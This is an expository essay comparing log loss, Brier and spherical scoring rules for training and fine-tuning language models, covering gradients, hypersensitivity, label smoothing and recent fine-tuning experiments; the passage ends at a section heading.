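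Delétang and colleagues tested language models as compressors on a billion bytes of Wikipedia. The ordinary compression program gzip reduced the text to 32.3% of its original size, and Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.9%. But that figure leaves out the model itself. Llama 2 and the compressed file together took up 14 times as much space as the original text. A transformer (the type of neural network used in most language models) with only 3.2 million parameters reduced the text to 17.7%, with its own size included. Models trained mainly on text also compressed other data. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, reduced image patches to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and speech recordings to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), the performance of such a compressor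 depends almost entirely on the quality of the model's forecasts.

The same arithmetic limits the extra loss from not knowing what kind of document one is reading. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance that a document is a legal contract, and averages the forecasts of a contract model with those of other models accordingly. The average gives any contract at least 1% of the probability the contract model gives it. Its total log loss is therefore at most log 100, or 4.6, higher than the contract model's, however long the document is. Delétang and colleagues give this bound for a mixture of all possible computer programs, each weighted by its length. Similar bounds exist for the Brier score but require a more complicated way of combining the forecasts.

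Log loss also measures how fast a gambler's money grows. Before each token, the gambler bets all their money, dividing it among the possible tokens in proportion to a model's probabilities p. A bookmaker with probabilities r pays 1/rᵢ dollars for each dollar on token i. When token i comes next, the gambler's money changes by a factor of pᵢ/rᵢ. Over a whole text, the logarithm of the total gain is the bookmaker's log loss minus the gambler's. If the gambler uses the correct forecast from the tea example and the bookmaker uses the too-sharp one, the gambler's average log gain is 0.314 per bet, which is growth of about 37% per bet. In the long run, the gambler's money grows fastest when it is divided according to the true probabilities.

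*lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* gives a related interpretation for people who buy forecasts. Suppose a buyer pays an expert b log rᵢ, where rᵢ is the probability that the expert's report r gave to the outcome that occurred. An honest expert then expects to receive −b times the entropy of their beliefs, so b is the price of a unit of information.

Both readings explain why log loss has no upper limit. An encoder can't store a token whose interval has zero width, and a gambler who stakes nothing on the next token loses everything. But most people don't use language models to compress files or bet on tokens. A lossless compressor must preserve misspellings as exactly as facts, while a developer may care much more about the facts.

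A defender of this view could answer that compression matters because of the capabilities it produces. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor and regards progress in compression as key to understanding progress in AI. That is a good reason to measure log loss, but it doesn't show that a model trained on the Brier score would be less capable.

### How hard each rule pushes

The argument about training dynamics makes a prediction that researchers can test. Training changes the logits, and the gradient of the loss shows how strongly each logit will move. Write y for the correct token and z for the logits. Under log loss with a softmax, the loss is

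L = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and its derivative with respect to the correct token's logit is

∂L/∂z_y = p_y − 1

The derivative of log loss with respect to the observed token's logit is negative, so training raises that logit. The derivative's magnitude is 1 minus the probability the model gave the token, so it is nearly 1 when that probability is close to zero.

For the other two rules, the calculation passes through the softmax, where a small rise in z_y changes each probability pⱼ at the rate pⱼ(1[j = y] − p_y), with the bracket equal to 1 only for the correct token. The Brier loss is −2p_y + Σⱼ pⱼ², so

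∂L/∂z_y = −2p_y(1 − p_y) + 2p_y² − 2p_y|p|² = −2p_y(1 − 2p_y + |p|²)

The spherical loss is −p_y/|p|. The length |p| changes at the rate (p_y² − p_y|p|²)/|p|, and the quotient rule gives

∂L/∂z_y = −(p_y/|p|)(1 − p_y²/|p|²)

Both results have a factor of p_y in front, so the push shrinks toward zero when the model gives the correct token a very low probability. This happens because both scores are bounded. When p_y is near zero, the score is already close to the worst it can be for that forecast. Doubling p_y from 0.001 to 0.002 hardly improves it, but lowers log loss by 0.69.

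| Forecast | Log | Spherical | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32,000 tokens equally likely | 1.00 | 0.0056 | 0.00006 |
| Correct token 0.001, one wrong token 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.0010 | 0.0040 |
| Correct token 0.5, one wrong token 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Correct token 0.9, one wrong token 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.036 |

An untrained network starts close to the top row. Because the units of a scoring rule are arbitrary, it is safest to compare values within a column. Under log loss, a token the model has learned nothing about gets twice the push of a half-learned token. It gets a 63rd of the half-learned token's push under the spherical score and an 8,000th under the Brier score. For a confident mistake, the fraction is about a 350th under the spherical score and a 125th under the Brier score, which reverses the order of those two rules.

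### Training from scratch

Shao and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch under each of the three rules. They used 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences, 35.8 million pairs in English and French, and 311,000 news articles with summaries. The translation vocabularies had roughly 32,000 tokens, as in the top row of the table. On all three datasets, the models trained with log loss learned fastest and ended with the best translations or summaries. The spherical score came second and the Brier score last in both speed and final quality.

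This is exactly the order expected from the gradients at a uniform start, which Shao and colleagues suggest as one cause. They also suggest that part of the gap may come from the learning rates and other settings, which they took from earlier work with log loss and did not retune for the other rules.

The overall weakness of the Brier gradient at the start of training is not enough to explain slow learning. Transformers are usually trained with an optimizer called Adam, which divides each parameter's average recent gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If every gradient were 16,000 times smaller, Adam would therefore take nearly the same steps. Adam also adds a tiny constant to the divisor, which could matter if the gradients were small enough.

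But Adam can't remove the differences in gradient size between tokens in the same batch. Once a model has half learned the common words, their gradients under the Brier score are thousands of times larger than those for words it hasn't started to learn, so they dominate the updates to the parameters that all words share. This could explain the order of the results, but the experiment didn't test it. It's also unclear whether the Brier models would have caught up with more training or had settled on a worse solution. Both rules did improve models that had already learned with log loss. This fits the gradient explanation, since by then the models give extremely low probabilities to fewer correct tokens.

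### Changing the output as well as the rule

The factor of p_y comes from combining a bounded score with a softmax. Sarkar notes that the theory of such losses separates the scoring rule from the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. A developer can therefore change that function and keep a squared-error rule.

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, did this with a function called sparsemax, which picks the probability vector closest to the logits and gives most tokens exactly zero. Its matching loss is

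L = ½(|e − z|² − |p − z|²)

where e has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. If the correct token has any probability at all, this works out to half the squared distance between p and e, which is the Brier loss up to a constant and a change of scale. If the correct token has zero probability, the loss also includes a penalty for how far its logit falls short. The derivative for the correct token's logit is p_y − 1 in both cases, the same as for log loss with a softmax.

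Peters and colleagues trained translation models from scratch with Adam, using either log loss with softmax, the sparsemax loss, or the 1.5-entmax loss, which is halfway between the other two. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and higher is better.

| | English to German | English to Japanese | Romanian to English | English to Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
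| Log loss with softmax | 21.86 | 25.21 | 29.12 | 28.12 |
| 1.5-entmax | 22.42 | 26.00 | 30.15 | 28.84 |
| Sparsemax | 20.82 | 23.84 | 29.20 | 28.03 |

Sparsemax was about level with log loss in Romanian and behind it in the other two columns, while the halfway loss scored best in all three. The attention mechanism, which selects relevant words from the source sentence, also varied among the same three functions, so the loss was not the only difference between the models. Peters and colleagues varied the loss and the attention separately in a simpler task, producing inflected forms such as *drawn* from *draw*. With softmax attention, accuracy was 93.2% with log loss and 94.6% with the sparsemax loss.

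So a squared-error rule can train a text model from scratch to a similar standard if the output function suits it. But the German-to-English sparsemax model gave nonzero probability to only about 8 of its nearly 18,000 vocabulary items on average. Its log loss is infinite whenever the real next word is one of the others, so perplexity can't measure its quality.

### Squared loss in classification

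The broadest evidence against a general advantage for log loss comes from classification. In *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, Hui and Belkin (2020) compared squared loss with log loss on 28 combinations of network and task in text, speech and vision. Squared loss did as well or better in 22 of them, including 12 of the 14 in text and 7 of the 8 in speech, though six of the text combinations only involved fine-tuning BERT, an already trained language model. The table gives the tasks that most resemble next-token prediction or have the most classes.

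| Task | Classes | Squared loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next character, text8 (accuracy) | 27 | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| Next character, enwik8 (accuracy) | 204 | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| Speech, Librispeech, older network (word errors) | 1,000 | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| Speech, Librispeech, transformer (word errors) | 1,000 | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| Images, ImageNet, ResNet-50 (accuracy) | 1,000 | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| Images, ImageNet, EfficientNet (accuracy) | 1,000 | 74.6% | 77.0% |

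Hui and Belkin, like Shao and colleagues, took most of their settings from work with log loss, but they raised the learning rate for squared loss. They also removed the softmax because it seemed to hinder training. Without it, the gradient for the correct class is proportional to the gap between the output and its target, and is not scaled down by a factor of p_y. Their results therefore don't contradict the gradient argument, and their trouble with the softmax may support it.

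They don't settle the question for language models either. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest output, while a language model generates text by sampling from its whole distribution. Without a softmax, the outputs can be negative and needn't add up to 1. For most tasks with many classes, Hui and Belkin also changed the loss to speed up training. With 1,000 classes, they gave errors on the correct class 15 times the weight and set its target to 30 instead of 1. The best output for a class with a true probability of 0.5 is then 28.1, or 94% of the target, so a developer would have to undo this distortion before reading the outputs as probabilities. Even with these changes, squared loss took longer to converge on some of the 1,000-class tasks, and a language model's vocabulary is many times larger.

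A small comparison from November 2026 favors log loss. *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) describes a system that identifies words from magnetic recordings of brain activity. With the rest of the system frozen, a final classifier trained with log loss ranked the right word among its top ten candidates more often than one trained with squared loss, by 2.77 percentage points (95% interval 0.83 to 4.43). Compared with an earlier method that ranked words by similarity, squared loss lowered accuracy on the top candidate by 4.23 points, while log loss left it almost unchanged.

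No one seems to have published an experiment in which large language models are trained from scratch under each of the three rules, with settings tuned for each. Shao and colleagues started from LLaMA models already trained with log loss, citing the cost of pretraining. So far, the evidence that log loss is better for pretraining comes from much smaller models, and it concerns the Brier and spherical scores combined with a softmax.

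## The view that log loss gives unlikely tokens too much weight

Log loss has no upper limit, so one token that the model assigned a probability near zero can outweigh many that it predicted well. Defenders of the rule accept this drawback because log loss measures code length, but critics think the rule gives improbable events far more influence than they deserve. The critics' objection predates language models and began as a dispute about how to judge theories.

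### Selten's objection

In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, the economist Selten (1998) argued for comparing theories that make probabilistic predictions with the Brier score, which economists call the quadratic score. Selten objected that log loss makes it "an unforgivable sin" for a theory to give zero probability to a very unlikely event that then happens.

Probabilities slightly above zero are also a problem for log loss. There is seldom a good theoretical reason to assign a rare event a probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻¹⁰. But if the event happens once, a theory that assigned it 10⁻¹⁰ loses 11.5 nats more than one that assigned it 10⁻⁵. It would have to do better by 0.01 nats on each of about 1,150 other observations to make up the difference. Under the Brier score, the two theories' losses on the event would differ by less than 0.0001.

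Selten called a scoring rule hypersensitive if its regret can be arbitrarily large even when the forecast is arbitrarily close to the truth in Euclidean distance and no probability is zero. Log loss is hypersensitive because its regret grows without limit as the forecast probability of a rare outcome approaches zero.

Selten also proposed a requirement called neutrality, under which the regret must stay the same if the forecast and the truth trade places. The Brier score meets it because its regret is a squared distance. In the tea example, the Brier regret between the correct forecast and the too-sharp one is 0.145 in both directions. The log loss regret is 0.314 if the first forecast is the truth and 0.227 if the second is, and the spherical score's regrets are 0.052 and 0.069, respectively.

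Selten proved that only the Brier score is neutral, apart from rescaled versions of it, if the rule must also treat all outcomes alike. The picture of the bowl and the plane shows why. Write G for the height of the bowl and G′ for its slope along the line from p to q. If the regret is the same in both directions, then

G(q) − G(p) = ½ [G′(p) + G′(q)] (q − p)

The bowl's rise between any two points must equal the distance between them times the average of the slopes there. This holds everywhere only if the slope changes at a constant rate, so the bowl is a parabola in every direction. If all outcomes are treated alike, the only remaining bowl is Σᵢ pᵢ², the Brier score's bowl. Bickel notes in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (2007) that Savage proved the same result for yes-or-no events in 1971.

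Evidence can accumulate faster against one theory than against another, even when the judge rightly favors neither in advance. Suppose an event never happens according to one theory and happens 1% of the time according to another. If the 1% theory is right, the first occurrence refutes the other. If the event never happens, each observation counts only slightly against the 1% theory, and no number of them can refute it outright. The log regrets, infinity and 0.010, measure the average evidence per observation against the wrong theory. The Brier score is neutral, with a regret of 0.0002 in both cases, so it misses this difference between the two mistakes.

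### Forecasts of zero

*In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* replies to Selten that an infinite penalty is reasonable when someone gives zero probability to an event that happens. Such a person would keep betting against the event and losing, and might conclude that they were hallucinating before they changed their mind. The penalty is modest for probabilities above zero, since even an outcome given a one-in-a-trillion chance produces a loss of only about 40 bits.

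The paper also argues that tiny probabilities have little effect on the expected log loss when they belong to a few exceptional outcomes, such as a coin landing on its edge. If that outcome has a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰, a forecast of 10⁻²⁰ adds only about 0.000000002 to the expected log loss. This answers the worry about expected scores, but it doesn't help someone whose only data set happens to contain the rare event.

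Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who proved the early version of Bernardo's theorem, had doubts about using the logarithmic rule and asked how a teacher could give a student a score of minus infinity. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes a course that did so. Students assigned a probability to each of four possible answers on a 15-question exam. Certainty in the right answer earned 6.7 points, and equal probabilities earned none. A student who assigned the right answer a probability of zero had to drop the course or fail it.

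Students could choose in advance to have their zeros replaced by a small number such as 0.001, which limited the penalty to about 27 points per question. Bickel considers the infinite penalty a benefit, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

A softmax gives language models the same protection because it never outputs an exact zero, so the loss doesn't become infinite in ordinary training. It does output very small probabilities, and critics of log loss object to how much these influence what the model learns.

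### Mistakes in the training text

With a softmax, the gradient of log loss with respect to the observed token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for that token. The gradient is therefore largest for the tokens the model gave the lowest probability, which include typos and factual errors as well as correct text it has not yet learned to predict.

Suppose one token in a hundred in the training text is a mistake to which the model gives a probability near zero, and the model gives each of the others a probability of 0.9. The mistakes then supply about 9% of the total gradient on the observed tokens' logits. If the model improves until it gives the other tokens 0.99, the mistakes supply about half.

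In pretraining, much of this effect cancels out. The average push on a token's logit in a given context is q − p, the token's true probability minus the model's. The model therefore raises a mistake's probability only until it roughly matches how often people make that mistake. This predicts the corpus correctly, although learning it uses some of the model's capacity. The criticism is stronger for fine-tuning, which may involve only thousands of examples, so fewer correct tokens offset each wrong one. Developers also care more at this stage about good answers than about predicting people's errors accurately.

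Shao and colleagues describe two early attempts to modify log loss for text generation. One is loss truncation, which Kang and Hashimoto introduced in 2020 and which, as its name suggests, cuts off the highest losses. The other is a method that Ji and colleagues published in 2023, which reweights log loss to bring training closer to the total variation distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

This distance never exceeds 1, and leaving out a token increases it by at most that token's true probability. But it is an f-divergence other than the KL divergence, so it is not the regret of any proper scoring rule. A developer who has only samples of text must therefore approximate it.

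### Fine-tuning with the Brier and spherical scores

The Brier and spherical scores are strictly proper and also give unlikely tokens less weight than log loss does. Shao and colleagues found that both did worse than log loss when used to train translation models from scratch, so they tried switching rules partway through. For English to German, they trained with log loss for 150,000 steps and with one of the other rules for the last 50,000, changing no other settings. The table also includes the method of Ji and colleagues and an improper loss, called Convex, that makes a model's forecasts sharper than the data. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person.

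| Training | English to German (BLEU) | English to French (BLEU) | News summaries (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss throughout | 27.61 | 41.92 | 39.72 |
| Total-variation method | 27.95 | 42.12 | 39.11 |
| Convex | 27.80 | 42.05 | 40.15 |
| Brier score at the end | 28.01 | 42.50 | 40.20 |
| Spherical score at the end | 28.07 | 42.09 | 40.20 |

The gains are small. In translation, the Brier and spherical scores produced four gains, all statistically significant except the spherical score's gain in French.

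The gains were larger for the LLaMA models, which Shao and colleagues fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions with answers from GPT-4. Averaged over four translation tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 17.6 BLEU after fine-tuning with log loss, 20.9 with the Brier score and 21.0 with the spherical score. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 20.7, 22.4 and 22.1. On MT-bench, a set of multi-turn questions, the Brier and spherical versions did better overall, especially at reasoning and extracting information, but the log-loss versions did better at writing, role-play and science questions.

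While the English-to-German model was training on the Brier or spherical score, its BLEU score rose but its log score fell sharply. Shao and colleagues suggest that training with different rules leads to the same optimum by different paths, so switching rules may help a stuck model improve. The model may instead be unable to reach the optimum. Because the Brier score hardly penalizes errors on unlikely words, the model may have become less accurate on those words in order to become more accurate on likely ones.

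### What BLEU measures

It isn't clear that the probabilities improved. Shao and colleagues generated translations by beam search, which extends several candidate translations word by word and keeps those with the highest total probability. BLEU then compares the top-ranked candidate with a human translation. The score depends on which candidate ranks first, so it may be the same whether the model gave a word in that candidate a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. A higher BLEU score is therefore evidence that the top-ranked translations improved, but only weak evidence that the probabilities did.

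The results for the Convex loss support this reading. That loss is minimized by the wrong distribution, yet it also raised BLEU, and it did almost as well as the two proper rules on summaries.

Shao and colleagues also found that BLEU can improve when the training target is too flat. Label smoothing, a common technique, flattens the target by mixing the true distribution with a small amount of the uniform one. On translations of TED talks into English from ten languages, it raised the average BLEU score from 32.81 to 33.91. Switching the unsmoothed models to the Brier or spherical score raised it only to 33.44 or 33.75, respectively. Because BLEU can improve when the target is either too sharp or too flat, we can't use it to judge which training rule gives the most accurate probabilities.

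The same experiment shows that ignoring unlikely tokens can lower BLEU. When Shao and colleagues switched the models trained with label smoothing to the Brier score, BLEU fell to 33.63. Applying the smoothing to the Brier score too raised it only to 33.80. They explain the weak effect with an example of 100 possible labels, one of which is certain to be right. A smoothed target gives that label 0.901 and each of the others 0.001. A model that ignores the smoothing and gives the correct label a probability of 1 has an expected Brier score of 0.802, barely below the best possible 0.812, while its expected log score is minus infinity. Shao and colleagues therefore added a logarithmic penalty for any token whose probability fell below the smoothed minimum. This raised BLEU to 34.49, the highest average in the experiment. Some of the weight that log loss gives unlikely tokens was therefore useful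 in this experiment, which had only about 200,000 sentence pairs per language.

### Losses that favor likely tokens

More recent work on fine-tuning goes further and gives up propriety. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied a family of losses that depend only on p, the probability of the observed token:

L = (1 − pᵃ)/a

The loss (1 − pᵃ)/a, where p is the probability the model gives the observed token, becomes log loss as a approaches zero. At a = 1 it is 1 − p, which researchers usually write as −p because the constant has no effect on training. The gradient on the observed token's logit has size pᵃ(1 − p). For a token with a probability of 0.01, that is 0.99 under log loss, 0.099 at a = 0.5 and 0.0099 under −p. The gradient is largest at a probability of 0.5 under −p, and at about 0.91 when a = 10.

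Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on worked solutions from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems. They also tried a version of log loss that skips every token with a probability below 0.2. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests, in percent.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Log loss | Log loss, unlikely tokens skipped | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.33 | 10.56 |
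| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.49 | 11.10 | 18.65 | 19.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.04 | 32.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 38.16 | 36.51 |

These differences are much larger than those in translation. On AIME 2024, the hardest of the tests, fine-tuning with log loss lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 6.04% to 2.70%, while fine-tuning with −p raised it to 8.75%.

The version that skips unlikely tokens keeps the logarithm but performs about as well as −p, so the harm seems to come from the unlikely tokens. In a test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the least likely tenth of the tokens accounted for most of the harm. Even before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the tokens in the solutions an average probability of 0.81. When such a model gives a token a very low probability, the token may be an error or part of an unusual way of writing a step the model could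 already do. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* reports similar results for the same model from a separate experiment, 23.46% with log loss and 35.84% with −p.

### What these losses reward

The losses in this family are improper for every a above zero. To find the best forecast, minimize the expected loss Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − pᵢᵃ)/a with the probabilities adding up to 1. For a between 0 and 1, moving a little probability from one token to another can't help at the minimum, so qᵢpᵢᵃ⁻¹ must be the same for every token. This gives

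pᵢ ∝ qᵢ^(1/(1−a))

At a = 0.5, the best forecast is proportional to the squares of the true probabilities. In the tea example, squaring (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives (0.36, 0.09, 0.01), and dividing by the total gives about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). This forecast has an expected loss of 0.644, compared with 0.679 for the true probabilities. When a is 1 or more, the best forecast gives *tea* a probability of 1.

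*Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* includes a theorem that the true distribution minimizes the expected loss for this family, but the tea example is a counterexample.

Lowering a language model's temperature setting sharpens its forecasts in the same way, without retraining. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula above does the same to the true distribution, with T = 1 − a. Training to the optimum with a = 0.5 should therefore produce the forecasts of a perfect log-loss model at temperature 0.5. The loss −p corresponds to temperature 0, at which the model always picks the most likely token. In practice, fine-tuning stops long before the optimum, so the models become sharper without becoming certain.

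In their mathematical analysis, Li and colleagues measure success by the chance that a token sampled from the model matches one sampled from the true distribution. A model maximizes that chance by giving the most likely token all the probability, so −p is a sensible loss for this goal. Answering a mathematics test with one correct answer per problem is fairly close to this goal. Li and colleagues don't claim that losses such as −p produce accurate probabilities.

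A developer can weaken the push on unlikely tokens without making the loss improper. The missing piece is a second term that covers the whole vocabulary:

L = (1 − pᵧᵃ)/a + (1/(1 + a)) Σⱼ pⱼ¹⁺ᵃ

Here pᵧ is the probability of the observed token y. When the forecast equals the truth, slightly raising any token's probability lowers the expected first term by exactly as much as it raises the second. At a = 1 the loss is 1 − pᵧ + ½ Σⱼ pⱼ². Doubling this gives, up to a constant, the Brier loss −2pᵧ + Σⱼ pⱼ², which is twice −pᵧ plus the squared length of the forecast vector.

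The corrected losses are called power scores. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned models with several of them and found that the Brier score gave good and stable results. Smaller values of a were also competitive, while larger ones usually did noticeably worse. Training on the NuminaMath solutions with the Brier score would help show how much of the benefit of −p comes from giving less weight to unlikely tokens and how much comes from sharper forecasts.

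### When ignoring unlikely tokens fails

An unlikely token may also be something the model needs to learn. Li and colleagues tested this with puzzles in which models must read words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. Before training, the models gave the correct tokens an average probability of about 0.01, so −p pushed on a typical correct token about a hundredth as hard as log loss did.

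After fine-tuning with log loss, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of the puzzles. With −p it solved none, and the average similarity of its answers to the correct ones fell from 45 out of 100 before training to 10. Training with −p had strengthened the model's wrong guesses. On medical questions, where p averaged about 0.5 before training, the two losses did about equally well.

The size of the gap on the puzzles is uncertain. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* reports that the same model solved only 0.78% of them when trained with log loss, and again solved none when trained with −p.

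Problems can also arise with familiar subjects. Yu, Liang and colleagues (*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, 2026) trained four models on mathematics solutions of different lengths. The short solutions came from NuminaMath, and Qwen3-4B wrote the others, using its step-by-step "thinking" mode for the longest. Each cell shows average percentage accuracy on five mathematics tests, first with log loss and then with −p.

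| Model | Solutions of about 426 tokens | About 1,337 tokens | About 9,062 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.8 / 37.4 | 42.8 / 44.1 | 45.6 / 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.3 / 43.0 | 47.5 / 48.4 | 56.1 / 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 / 33.9 | 39.2 / 39.6 | 46.4 / 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.3 / 21.8 | 29.2 / 29.6 | 30.3 / 23.3 |

The advantage of −p is large for short solutions, almost disappears for medium ones and reverses for long ones. Every model was most accurate when trained with log loss on the longest solutions. Li and colleagues found their large gains using the same collection that the short solutions here came from, so those gains may not carry over to the long reasoning traces that developers use to train reasoning models.

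Yu and colleagues think the reason is that long traces contain many turning points, marked by words such as "wait" and "alternatively". These are hard to predict but essential to the reasoning, and −p gives them little weight. As evidence, Yu and colleagues point out that two of the models trained with −p seemed not to have learned when to stop. Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 29,000 tokens per answer after training with −p, compared with 14,000 after training with log loss. But both Qwen3 models wrote shorter answers with −p than with log loss and still lost accuracy, so a failure to stop can't be the whole explanation.

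Their results also suggest that −p works partly by sharpening. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B-Base was right in 19.1% of its attempts and solved 62.8% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training on correct medium-length solutions with −p raised the first figure to 44.1% but left the second almost unchanged, at 62.5%. Training on them with log loss raised the figures to 42.8% and 69.6%. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar gap between the two losses, while the other two models in that comparison showed almost none. Yu and colleagues sampled these answers at temperature 1, where a log-loss model has the most to gain from sharpening, so testing both kinds of model at lower temperatures would make the comparison fairer.

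*Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* proposes a compromise called Dynamic Entropy Fine-Tuning (DEFT), which sets *a* separately for each forecast to the sum of the squared probabilities, which also appears in the Brier score. The loss is then close to log loss when the probability is spread over many tokens and close to −p when it is concentrated on one. With DEFT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 36.55% on the mathematics tests, slightly better than with −p, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 43% of the character puzzles. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on a mixture of general and reasoning tasks, DEFT gave the best overall average, although −p still did better in mathematics.

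DEFT is improper too. As a forecast gets sharper, its sum of squares rises, which raises *a* and makes the loss favor a still sharper forecast. In the tea example, this sharpening stops only when the forecast gives *tea* a probability of 1.

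## What each rule charges for errors on rare tokens

The penalty for an error on an unlikely token varies greatly between strictly proper rules, although none of them pushes forecasts towards certainty as DEFT does. Suppose the next word is *tea* with probability 0.99 and *cocoa* with probability 0.01. The table shows the regret for four forecasts of the probability of *cocoa*, with the remaining probability on *tea*.

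| Forecast for *cocoa* | Log loss | Brier score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.0162 | 0.0050 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.00016 | 0.00004 |
| 0.000001 | 0.082 | 0.00020 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.00020 | 0.00005 |

In the second row, *cocoa* comes up one time in a hundred, and the log loss is then log 10, or 2.303, higher than under the correct forecast. That adds 0.0230 to the average log loss. The forecast also gives *tea* slightly too much probability, which lowers the average by 0.0090, so the regret is 0.0141. Both probabilities are off by 0.009, so the regret under the Brier score is 2 × 0.009², or 0.00016.

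Once the forecast for *cocoa* is far below 0.01, lowering it further barely worsens the expected Brier and spherical scores. Expected log loss, however, rises by 0.023 each time the forecast falls by another factor of ten. Selten called this property hypersensitivity.

### Comparing rules with different units

Finite penalties in different columns aren't directly comparable, because each rule's units are arbitrary, though an infinite penalty is infinite in any units. If the rules are first scaled to give the same penalty for some ordinary mistake, their penalties for other mistakes can be compared fairly. A convenient choice is a slight error in the predicted probability of heads for a fair coin. Log loss in natural logarithms and the Brier score already give the same penalty for this error, and the spherical score does too after multiplication by 1.41.

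For yes-or-no questions, such as whether *cocoa* comes next, there is an exact way to do this. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, start from a formula for the regret of any smooth proper rule:

regret = ∫ (t − q) w(t) dt, from t = q to t = p

Here w(t) is the weight of errors at probability level t. It is 1/(t(1 − t)) for log loss, 4 for the Brier score and (t² + (1 − t)²)^(−3/2) for the spherical score. The table shows these weights scaled to agree at t = 0.5.

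| Probability level | Log loss | Brier score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 4 | 1.4 |

The Brier score penalizes a small error in a probability near 1% as much as an error of the same size near 50%. Log loss penalizes the error 25 times as much near 1% as near 50%, and the spherical score only about a third as much.

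### Leaking probability onto wrong tokens

A model can also make the opposite mistake and give probability to tokens that can't come next. Suppose *tea* is certain, but the model gives it only 1 − e and spreads the remaining e thinly over 200,000 other tokens. For small e, the regrets are

log loss: −log(1 − e) ≈ e

Brier score: e² + e²/200,000 ≈ e²

spherical score: about e²/400,000

A leak of 1% therefore adds 0.01 to the log loss and 0.0001 to the Brier score, in units that make the two rules agree on coin flips. It adds less than a billionth to the spherical loss, because a leak spread over so many tokens hardly changes the direction of the forecast vector. If the whole leak went to one wrong token, the increase in the Brier score would double to 0.0002 and the increase in the spherical loss would rise to 0.00005. The log loss would stay the same, since it depends only on the probability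 of *tea*.

People often blame log loss for leaks, where a model gives too much probability to words that don't fit the context. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. On their account, the uniform part prevents the huge loss that would result if the next word were one the model had given almost no probability.

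In the *cocoa* example, the log loss penalty is 0.0141 for a forecast that is 0.009 too low but only 0.0026 for one that is 0.009 too high, so a model that must err in one direction does better to err high. Under the Brier score, the penalty is 0.00016 for both errors. Since even the smaller log loss penalty is 16 times the Brier penalty, switching to the Brier score would also weaken the penalty for forecasts that are too high.

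Any strictly proper rule, including log loss, encourages hedging, because a model scores best by averaging over contexts it can't tell apart. These penalties alone don't settle which rule would produce a model that leaks more probability onto wrong tokens, because a model trained with the Brier score can also drop most of the tail, including real words, with little penalty.

### A tail that bounded scores barely notice

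In the label-smoothing example of Shao and colleagues, the 99 unlikely labels together hold 9.9% of the probability. Under the Brier score, the penalty for giving them all zero probability is only 0.0099, half the penalty for predicting a 60% chance of heads for a fair coin. Under the spherical score, the penalty is 0.000055, about 1/250 of that score's penalty for the same coin prediction.

For m labels and a smoothing factor ε, the logarithmic term that they added to the score as a remedy is

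(ε/m) Σⱼ 1[pⱼ < ε/m] log pⱼ

In the example, ε is 0.1 and m is 100, so the term applies to any label with a probability below 0.001. If all 99 fall just below that threshold, the term lowers the score by 0.68, about 70 times the Brier score's reduction for dropping the tail. Unlike the Brier score's gradient, the term's gradient on a label's logit stays at about 0.001 however unlikely the label becomes. The target has no label below the threshold, so the best forecast incurs no penalty and the rule remains strictly proper.

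The translation results fit this explanation. Smoothing the target alone raised the average BLEU score by only 0.03 points with the spherical score, the flatter of the two, and by 0.17 points with the Brier score. Adding the logarithmic term raised the average BLEU score with the spherical score by another 0.54 points.

### Small leaks in long texts

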